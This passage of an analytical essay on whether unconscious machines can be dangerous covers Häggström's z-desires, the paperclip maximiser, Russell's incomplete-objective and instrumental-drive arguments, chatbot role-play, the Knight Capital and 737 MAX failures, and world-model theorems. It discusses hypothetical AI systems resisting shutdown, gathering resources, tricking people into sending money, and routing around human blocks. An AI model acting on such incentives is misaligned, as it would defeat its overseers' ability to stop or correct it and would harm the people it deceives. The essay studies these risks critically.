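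The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, argues that a machine without a conscious mind could turn on us even if the Chinese room argument is sound. He starts from Searle's admission that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires without being real ones. Häggström calls them *z-beliefs* and *z-desires*, with "z" for "zombie". A human being can form new desires, such as wanting Manchester United to win the league or wanting to wipe out humanity. Because the duplicate behaves just as a human would, Searle has to accept that it can form the matching z-desires or withdraw his admission.

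Häggström expects some readers to find this example too exotic, so he also gives the example of a chess program. The program uses a set of adjustable numbers to assign a value to each position, and it tunes those numbers by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may end up valuing certain pawn structures highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, one of the board's columns. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. One can insist that the program has only a z-desire to do so, but that does not change how it plays.

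Bostrom imagines a machine whose builders want it to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is intelligent enough to predict that people will interfere, it forms the z-desire to get rid of them. Häggström asks why this machine couldn't form a z-desire about us if a chess program can form one about its rooks without supervision.

Searle could answer that the rooks serve the goal of winning, which the programmers did choose. He said that the real contest in 1997 was between Kasparov and a team of engineers. But the paperclip machine also keeps the goal its builders gave it, and the harm comes from a means they didn't foresee. Häggström shows only that this is possible. A chess program's unexpected moves are confined to a board, and he doesn't estimate how likely a machine is to find such a means in the wider world or be able to carry it out.

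### When the objective leaves something out

The paperclip goal is deliberately silly, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has described how a sensible goal could also lead to trouble. Russell (2014) replied to other sceptics in *Of myths and moonshine*, a month after Searle's review appeared. He wrote that the main concern was machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, presented the comment as a description of its own position.

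Russell called a decision "high-quality" if its expected results score well on the measure the designer has specified. That measure may leave out things people value. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the measure includes only *k* of them, Russell says that an optimiser, a system that searches for the highest score, will often push the others to extreme values. We may hate the solution if one of those variables matters to us.

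Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work this out for a system that chooses what people see in an online feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the feed at the sum of its scores on all four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality.

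The table gives illustrative numbers for such a feed, with a floor of zero under each quality.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score the system maximises | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

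At first everyone is better off, which is one reason the problem is easy to miss. Then total value falls while the score keeps rising. Diversity and well-being use up attention without adding to the score, so the system raises the score by sacrificing whatever is left of them. As the score rises by its last 0.14, the designers lose about 1.86 in total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual decline whichever pair of qualities the designers measured.

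They also prove a more general result. Roughly, optimising an incomplete measure will eventually push total value below any given level if the omitted quantities can fall far enough and no available gain in one thing can make up for an unlimited loss in another. For this to happen, the system doesn't need to wish the community harm or even represent the community's well-being.

This depends on the omitted things competing with the measured ones for some limited resource, as all four do in the example. Many things don't compete this way. A thermostat ignores the colour of the curtains without affecting it. People can also revise the measure as they go, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can make the system beneficial again, at least in theory.

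An imperfect measure need not be disastrous, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a simple bound on the damage. If the measure is never wrong by more than *ε* about any course of action open to the system, the course the system chooses is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, because the measure can overrate the chosen course by *ε* and underrate the best by *ε*. But the bound requires this accuracy for every available course of action, and a measure may be accurate for everything engineers have tested and badly wrong about some strange plan that only a powerful optimiser would find. Hibbard mentions one such plan, in which a machine that works for people's approval modifies the people.

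### Staying switched on and gaining resources

Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Bostrom's example, which MIRI quotes, is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It can't calculate once someone has switched it off, and it calculates faster with more processors. The same is true if its goal is to count grains of sand. Very different goals can therefore give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. Philosophers call such reasons *instrumental*.

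Levine, following Searle, thinks that if we changed our computers' instructions to keep ourselves in charge, they would have "no objection". Perhaps they would feel none, but suppose a system ranks plans by their chance of completing its task, and that chance is 90% if it keeps running and 30% if someone switches it off now. It will rank a plan that keeps it running above one that lets people switch it off, whether or not it resents anything.

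The preference disappears if the numbers change. For example, the system would rank being replaced above continuing if its replacement had a 95% probability of finishing the task. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that continuing is also useless when the task is complete, and that designers may choose an objective that favours accepting an authorised interruption. They take a similar view of resources. If gaining new options has no downside and the system keeps all its old ones, its best achievable result can't get worse, but it might not improve. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke the people who had them before.

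A larger gap separates these calculations from a forecast, because they describe what an ideal optimiser would choose and engineers don't build ideal optimisers. Engineers reward a system's outputs during training, but the trained system may not try to maximise reward when people use it. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, an incentive in an idealised model doesn't show that a learned system will act on it, "much less do so successfully". Russell's claim about *any* sufficiently capable system is therefore too strong without further assumptions. Predicting that a particular system will resist shutdown requires evidence about its behaviour, its access and the safeguards around it. None of that evidence has to be about consciousness, so the gap doesn't support Searle's argument.

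### Playing the part

Häggström and Russell both describe machines with a fairly settled aim. A language model might have no settled aim and still be able to imitate someone who has one. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, or a range of possible characters. Its training text includes plenty of science fiction in which a threatened computer fights to survive. If a user threatens to shut the chatbot down, a plausible way to continue the conversation is to play such a computer.

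Like Searle, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds don't think a chatbot that acts as if it wants to survive has a real instinct for survival. But they argue that a chatbot playing such a character could do at least as much harm as a person who really wants to survive, provided it can act outside the conversation, for instance by sending emails or using a bank account. Someone it tricked into transferring money would lose the money whether or not the chatbot really wanted to survive.

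Playing a character does not make a language model's actions harmless. If a model plays a thief and has a working password, it can use the password to open the real account. An actor who plays a murderer, by contrast, carries a blunt knife and knows not to hurt the rest of the cast. Whether a model also keeps track of the truth while it plays a character is a question for experiments. Either way, the model may not stay in character. It may play a schemer in one reply and a helpful clerk in the next, and a long campaign of harm would require it to keep playing the schemer, or at least to keep following the plan.

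### What survives of Searle's case

Searle could still be right about the danger if machines needed consciousness to have the dangerous abilities in the first place. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, because we don't understand consciousness well enough to know what it does for us. But this would be an argument about what unconscious machines can do, and Searle had granted them those abilities for the sake of argument. It also gets weaker each time a program learns to do something that once seemed to need a mind, unless the programs are already conscious.

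His account matters more for blame. If a computer has no conscious intentions, it can't be a murderer, and it would make no sense to call it cruel or expect remorse from it. Blame for what it does would have to fall on people, such as those who built it, chose its objective or ignored a warning. That is compatible with Häggström's argument, since builders can be at fault for releasing a machine whose plans they couldn't foresee. It may also mean that a machine sometimes does great harm for which nobody deserves much blame.

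Whether an AI system is conscious also affects how we should treat it. MIRI compares AI systems to bears. People can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and finding out would probably not change the advice to hikers, though it would affect how we ought to treat bears for their own sake. Likewise, if an AI system were conscious, its happiness would count morally, but if Searle is right that computers are not conscious, switching one off does it no wrong.

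Searle was also right that people read minds into machines too easily. Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication writing in The Hedgehog Review, accepts that computers have no psychological reality but thinks we already behave as though they believe and desire things. He considers this a greater danger than any future machine with real intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki worry about the same habit for a different reason: talk of ambition or resentment makes the danger seem to depend on hostility. An engineer watching for signs of hatred could easily overlook a feed that is slowly harming its users' well-being. Words for mental states are safer when we use them to predict what a system will do, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

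## Knight Capital and the Boeing 737 MAX: harm by machines that could not check their facts

Two well-documented accidents suggest that a machine can do harm without being able to tell what is true. In 2012 a program at the trading firm Knight Capital, which had no information about a fact it needed, lost the firm more than $460 million in under an hour's trading. In 2018 and 2019 flight-control software acting on false information played a central part in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Neither program had a plan to harm anyone. Saba concluded that language models "can never be harmful" because they can't tell what is true, but that reasoning would imply that these simpler programs were harmless too.

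### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight was a large American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the accident there and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

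Knight sent orders to the stock exchanges through an automatic router. Each order reached the router as a *parent* order, say to buy 1,000 shares. The router could then send out several smaller *child* orders, depending on how many shares were available and where. If each child order bought 100 shares, ten would complete the parent order, and then the router should stop.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, kept a running count as child orders went through and stopped sending them when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code, where Power Peg could no longer use it. Knight did not test afterwards whether Power Peg would still stop.

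This did no harm while Power Peg was unused. But in July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router, because the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would switch on only the new function. But the technician who copied the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

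The programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Without the count to stop it, the server kept sending child orders, and the exchanges filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. These positions caused the $460 million loss. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and others got better ones.

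The SEC found that another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them.

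Saba wrote that an entity that couldn't tell whether it had achieved a subgoal might still be stuck at that subgoal, and he inferred that a machine with this defect can't cause harm. Knight's server got stuck in this way, and that caused the damage. With a working count, the server would have bought what the customers wanted and stopped. Saba's tracking premise could still be true, since the server did fail to follow the procedure its programmers had in mind.

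### Open and closed loops

Engineers call a controller *open-loop* if it acts without measuring the result. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, runs for its twenty minutes even in the rain. A *closed-loop* controller, such as McCarthy's thermostat, measures the result and adjusts what it does next.

An open-loop controller chooses its next action from the wanted result alone. A closed-loop controller also uses the measured result so far, and often acts only on the difference between the two. For the parent order above, the wanted result is 1,000 shares and the measured result is the number bought. After ten child orders the difference is zero, so the router should stop. When Knight moved the counting function, it removed the number bought from Power Peg's calculation. The action then depended only on the 1,000-share target, which never changed, so the code sent the eleventh child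 order just as it had sent the first.

Outside the router, people had to do the checking. Senior staff had a screen that showed the firm's positions, and as the market opened they saw a large one building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router, and the screen didn't display it, so whoever was watching had to know it already. In very heavy trading, the screen also ran late and gave inaccurate figures.

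The staff then had to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

Feedback helps only if the measurement is right. Knight had already had a smaller accident because a system had false price data. One weekend in October 2011, it ran a disaster-recovery test with made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to offer prices to the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

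### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a similar problem with far worse results. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the aircraft's history in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines on an aircraft that sits close to the ground, so it mounted them higher and further forward than before. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. In some manoeuvres near a stall, pilots felt the control column slacken, but US rules required a smooth response.

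Boeing's remedy was a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, explained how MCAS worked in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019). MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps in (flaps are wing panels extended for take-off and landing). It pushed the nose down if the sensor's reading was above a threshold, and moved the stabiliser back once the reading had dropped far enough. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds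 later, MCAS started again.

This is a closed loop, and it works well as long as the sensor is accurate. Lowering the nose reduces the true angle, the reading falls with it, and MCAS stops. But if the sensor reads *b* degrees too high, MCAS will keep acting until the true angle *a* plus *b* is below the threshold *t*, which means until *a* is below *t* − *b*. With an error of 21 degrees and a threshold of, say, 12, the true angle would have to fall below −9 degrees before MCAS stopped.

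So unlike Knight's router, MCAS had a functional belief about the relevant fact. That belief was about as simple as the thermostat's, and it was false when the sensor failed. The second sensor could have exposed the error, but MCAS did not compare the two readings.

Some of Boeing's engineers had raised this risk. The House Committee found an email from December 2015 in which one of them asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the system did some checking. Six months later another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that "MCAS shuts down immediately". Boeing had also built a gentler version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

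As at Knight, another part of the machine could have revealed the error. Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and decided it didn't affect safety.

### Lion Air flight 610

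On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a reconditioned sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee credits a third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, with recognising the problem. On his advice the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and landed safely. The captain reported several faults afterwards but didn't mention the switches.

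The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning, at about 6:20, with 189 people on board. A stall warning started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. Two minutes later, after the flaps had fully retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disarmed MCAS. They couldn't have known this, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had asked the US regulator to let it remove MCAS from the manual in March 2016, a few hours after its managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser about four times as far as the earlier one.

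At 6:25 the flaps retracted again and MCAS resumed. KNKT's timeline lists 26 automatic nose-down commands in the six and a half minutes from then to the end of the recording. For the first five minutes the pilots countered every one with the switches on the control wheel. The stabiliser setting, or trim, moved back and forth between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Meanwhile the first officer was reading out a checklist for unreliable airspeed, one of the faults they could see.

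Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The table shows what happened in the last minute.

| Local time | Automatic nose-down command | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim recorded | Pull on the first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
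| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 6:31:53 | until the recording ended | none | not given | not given |

In the first four exchanges, the automatic commands lasted 23 seconds in total and the first officer's opposing commands lasted 10, so the aircraft ended each exchange further nose-down than the captain had left it. The first officer was also pulling back hard on the control column. On other 737s this would have stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS couldn't have worked otherwise. The aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died.

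Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes a similar failure. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. Four automatic nose-down commands followed. The third had no effect, but after the fourth the aircraft went into a dive, even though the crew were pulling back on the controls with up to 110 lb of force.

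### Does this count as danger?

Saba could accept all of this and say he meant something else. He set aside storms and misused tools at the start, and he could also set aside a badly installed router and a badly designed flight program, since neither program decided to hurt anyone. The investigators mostly looked for fault in people and organisations. The SEC penalised Knight for its poor controls, and the House Committee blamed Boeing's design and the regulator's oversight.

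He could add that neither machine could adapt once people understood it. Cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor stopped MCAS, which could not restore it. Boeing later changed the program to act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited the program's effect so that pilots could always override it with the control column. MCAS could not respond to those changes as a saboteur might, by tampering with both sensors.

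With this defence, Saba's claim holds in the narrow sense of "dangerous". Familiar safeguards, such as a second technician or a second sensor, would have made a real difference, and would have kept working because neither program could look for a way round them.

Software that bears no one ill will can still be harmful, as it was at Knight Capital and on the 737 MAX. Both cases are better described as automation failures than as misuse, because the carelessness came earlier, when people built and installed the machines. Knight's customers placed ordinary orders, and the Lion Air pilots could hardly misuse a program that nobody had told them about.

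Anyone who offers this defence also accepts that, for this sort of harm, a poor grasp of the facts makes a machine more dangerous. Knight needed a program that could register when an order was complete, and Boeing's repair made MCAS compare the readings from the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. Each remedy improves the machine's grasp of the facts, if only in the modest sense.

### The time it takes to understand a machine

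The point about adaptation holds only if people understand the machine soon enough. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and for part of that time they were making things worse. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds. The House Committee found that in Boeing's own simulator tests in 2012, one test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The test didn't include all the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. On the real flights, these alarms made it harder for the crews to see what was wrong.

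Somebody else's understanding of the problem did not prevent either crash. One Lion Air crew worked out what to do on the evening of 28 October, but nobody told the next crew, who died flying the same aircraft the following morning. The Ethiopian crash came more than four months later, after the US regulator had issued an emergency directive in response to the first. The third nose-down command on the Ethiopian flight may have moved nothing because the crew had cut the power to the motor, as the first Lion Air crew had done. If so, the power was back on by the fourth command.

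A machine is dangerous if it is safe only when a frightened crew make the right diagnosis in a few seconds. Investigators still disagree about how much difference better flying could have made, and NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, criticised the Ethiopian inquiry for paying too little attention to human performance. After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing and the regulators changed it, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. That was long enough to understand the fault properly, and MCAS did nothing to obstruct the changes.

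### A machine that pushes back

MCAS is harder to dismiss than Knight's router because it comes close to having a goal, which is to get the angle reading below the threshold. It pushed the nose down again after the captain corrected it, more than twenty times, which might have looked like determination to someone who knew nothing about its design.

A machine can work persistently against people without having any beliefs about them, because a closed loop corrects whatever moves its measurement away from the target. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat turns the heating on without representing the window or the person who opened it. MCAS likewise had no representation of the pilots as people with aims, but it could still oppose them because their efforts to raise the nose left the false reading above the threshold.

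MCAS could lower the nose only by moving the stabiliser, so anyone who cut the power to the stabiliser's motor could stop it. A more capable machine might have detected that the motor was dead and lowered the nose another way, such as with the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that the pilots' column controls. To choose the elevators because the stabiliser no longer worked, it would have needed some representation of what each of them does to the aircraft.

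If Saba's reassurance depends on a machine being unable to find another route when people block the first one, it is about what that particular machine can do, not about whether machines have beliefs in a demanding sense. MCAS's design left it unable to find another route, but that limit doesn't carry over to a language-model agent that can read an error message and try a different command.

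## Whether reaching many-step goals requires a model of the world

A machine that finds another route when people block the first one seems to need some idea of where each route leads. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better without an internal model of its surroundings, because the world can serve as its own model. The robot can look at a room again instead of consulting a stored map, which may be out of date.

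His laboratory built a robot called Herbert to collect drink cans from offices. One part of Herbert drove it up to anything shaped like a can and stopped it there, without sending a message to the arm. The arm reached out whenever the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can straight into the hand, Herbert still carried it off.

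Herbert moved from one step to the next based on evidence, as Saba thought a plan required, but nothing inside it represented the plan or predicted what would happen next. It was also unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole job without a fault. It could do only that job, so nobody could ask it to fetch a newspaper instead of cans, or to take the stairs if the lift was broken.

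Engineers have since trained agents to handle a wide range of tasks without building a model of the world into them. This seems to support Brooks, though such an agent might have learned a model anyway.

### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. The proof doesn't depend on how engineers built or trained the agent.

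The *environment* in the theorem is a finite set of states and a set of at least two actions. Each action taken in a state has a fixed probability *P* of leading to any other state or back to the same one. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. The first state is the robot at the closed door, the action is a push, the next state is the robot at the open door, and *P* is 0.7. The theorem assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

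A *goal-conditioned agent* is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns the next action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be linked in a chain, where the agent must achieve each subgoal before moving on to the next, much as in Saba's account of a plan. A goal can also be a choice between two or more chains. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by completing a series of steps in order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of subgoals in the longest chain is the goal's *depth*, written *n*.

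The *failure rate*, *δ*, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 90% as often, or 54% of the time. It must meet this 90% requirement for every goal up to depth *n*.

"World model" has a narrow meaning here. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the phrase for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of the probabilities *P*. They prove that someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can work out every *P* with an error no larger than

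√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For an event as uncertain as a coin toss (*P* = 0.5) and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, if the agent can handle goals of depth 51. At depth 501, it is at most √(0.5/450), or about 0.033. The table adds an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

| Failure rate | Largest error at depth 51 | At depth 501 | At depth 5,001 |
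|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

Even the poor agent must carry accurate information if it keeps up its modest success rate over very long chains.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 501 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be about 0.002, twice the probability itself. So a competent agent may act as though a rare accident could never happen.

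### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how often the stiff door opens, but can only watch what the robot does. She gives it a goal with two branches. In one, the robot rings a bell and then pushes the door ten times, returning to the closed door after each push, and the door opens at most *k* times. In the other, the robot flashes a lamp, makes the same ten pushes, and the door opens more than *k* times. The bell and the lamp only show which branch the robot has picked. Since the robot can't affect how often the door opens, picking a branch amounts to betting on whether it will open more than *k* times.

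| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings (bell) | Chance of more than *k* openings (lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible robot flashes the lamp when *k* is 6 or less and rings the bell when it is 7 or more. The researcher sees it switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates that the door opens on 70% of pushes. More pushes would give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper. Each push adds two subgoals, one for making the push and one for its result, and the signal at the start adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

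A less competent robot can switch at the wrong value of *k*, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can pick the worse branch only if that branch is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could ring the bell when *k* is 6, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, but not when *k* is 5. Its switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, so the researcher's estimate will lie between 0.6 and 0.8. She can repeat this for every state, action and outcome until she has a complete model.

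The same procedure can reveal an agent's mistakes. A robot that wrongly treated the door as opening on three pushes in ten would switch at 3 instead of 7. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, the procedure recovers that model, right or wrong. This is close to inferring a functional belief from behaviour. However, this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that there is one.

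That distinguishes the main theorem from older results in decision theory, which show that a sufficiently consistent agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Dennett faced the same problem with his lectern, to which one can also attribute beliefs and desires. The main theorem avoids this problem because the probabilities it recovers are those of the actual environment, and an agent can't meet the standard by luck across so many goals.

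### Short-sighted and single-purpose machines

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for goals with only one subgoal. To check whether this was a weakness in their proof, Richens and colleagues studied agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. They proved that such an agent's behaviour puts no limit on any of the probabilities.

An agent of this kind has to pick the action most likely to achieve the desired result at the next step, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. If the robot pushes the door instead of pulling it, the researcher can infer that pushing works at least as often as pulling, but not whether both work 99% of the time or 1%. The flight software on the 737 MAX could likewise push the nose down whenever a reading was too high without predicting what would happen next.

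In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Richens and colleagues point out that its definition of a model is so loose that a regulator that does the same thing in every state could count as one.

Reaching a goal with many steps doesn't by itself require a model of the world, either. A machine that always dials the same six numbers can open one particular safe without any model of how locks work, though it will fail once the owner changes the combination. The theorem's requirement of a model applies only to agents that can pursue many different long goals set by someone else.

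Herbert is therefore not a counterexample, since it had only one task. The theorem is also compatible with part of Brooks's original point. He objected mainly to explicit models, the kind that engineers store in a separate part of the machine for it to use before each move. An agent could satisfy the theorem without an explicit model, as long as its way of choosing actions contained the same information. But it can't become broadly competent at many-step goals without learning how its surroundings respond to its actions.

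### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

No real agent meets a fixed standard on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents fall short. They randomly generated a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in this world, with ten agents for each amount. Even the most experienced agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them.

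A simplified version of the procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, its average error in recovering the probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. The procedure can apparently recover a good model from an agent that fails at some goals, as long as the agent does well on average.

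This is weaker evidence against Brooks than it might seem, because Richens and colleagues gave every agent an explicit model, which it filled in from experience and used to plan. The procedure did not read that model directly, so the test shows that someone can recover a model from outside when there is one. A stronger test would be to train agents without a built-in model and check whether the procedure still recovers one.

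Two further assumptions are that the agent never acts at random and that it always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both. Randomness helps hide what an agent has learned. If the robot chooses between the bell and the lamp by tossing a fair coin, its choice reveals nothing, yet it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee then holds, but with larger errors. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

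The result is odder for agents that can't see the true state. If the robot has no sensors, it can wander at random once it has rung the bell or flashed the lamp, because with no time limit it will eventually push the door ten times. It needs information about the door to place its bet, but it never needs to find out where it is or how many times it has pushed. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

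The robot is a problem for Saba's tracking premise, since it completes a long chain of subgoals without registering any of them. But it succeeds only because it has unlimited time. A burglar who wandered round a bank at random would probably be caught before he found the safe open. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if delay carried a penalty. The result can also fail if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. If every state looks the same to an agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly while containing no information about the underlying world.

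### The price of forgetting

For an agent with limited senses, the more practical question is what it has to remember. The baker who fills the sugar jar with salt has to remember doing it, because the jar looks the same afterwards. Suppose she has to bet on whether the next cake will taste salty, and the chance is 90% if she has already made the switch and 10% if she hasn't. If nothing in her memory distinguishes the two cases, she has to bet the same way in both. Over equal numbers of each, she will win half her bets, about 44% fewer than the 90% she would win if she remembered.

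Nayebi (2026) generalized this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, and an event has a probability of at least ½ + *γ* after one of them and at most ½ − *γ* after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases will fall short of the best possible success rate on bets about that event by an average of at least 2*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*). For the baker, *γ* is 0.4, which gives the 44%. An agent that does better must have a memory that differs between the two histories.

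The repaired version of Saba's argument relied on the same reasoning, and Nayebi adds a measure of how much worse a system does without the distinction. Nayebi's result also requires only good *average* performance on the bets, which is a more realistic standard for machines than success at every goal.

Nayebi stresses that tasks only force an agent to keep the distinctions they test. The baker, for example, has no reason to remember the colour of the jar's lid unless a bet depends on it. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that agents whose skills carry over from one task to another must encode a predictive model of part of the world.

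### How much of the world, and in what form

Together, these theorems make it implausible that a machine could be broadly competent at long goals without containing any information about how the world works. That supports the repaired argument. It also means that people can't reassure themselves that an AI system will be highly capable at many long tasks but have nothing inside it that tracks the facts those tasks depend on. Saba's doubts about neural networks would then have to be doubts about what they can do. If a language-model agent manages a wide variety of long tasks, that is evidence that it has the information. It isn't proof, because real offices and computer networks, unlike the environments in the theorems, don't have a small, fixed set of states with probabilities that never change.

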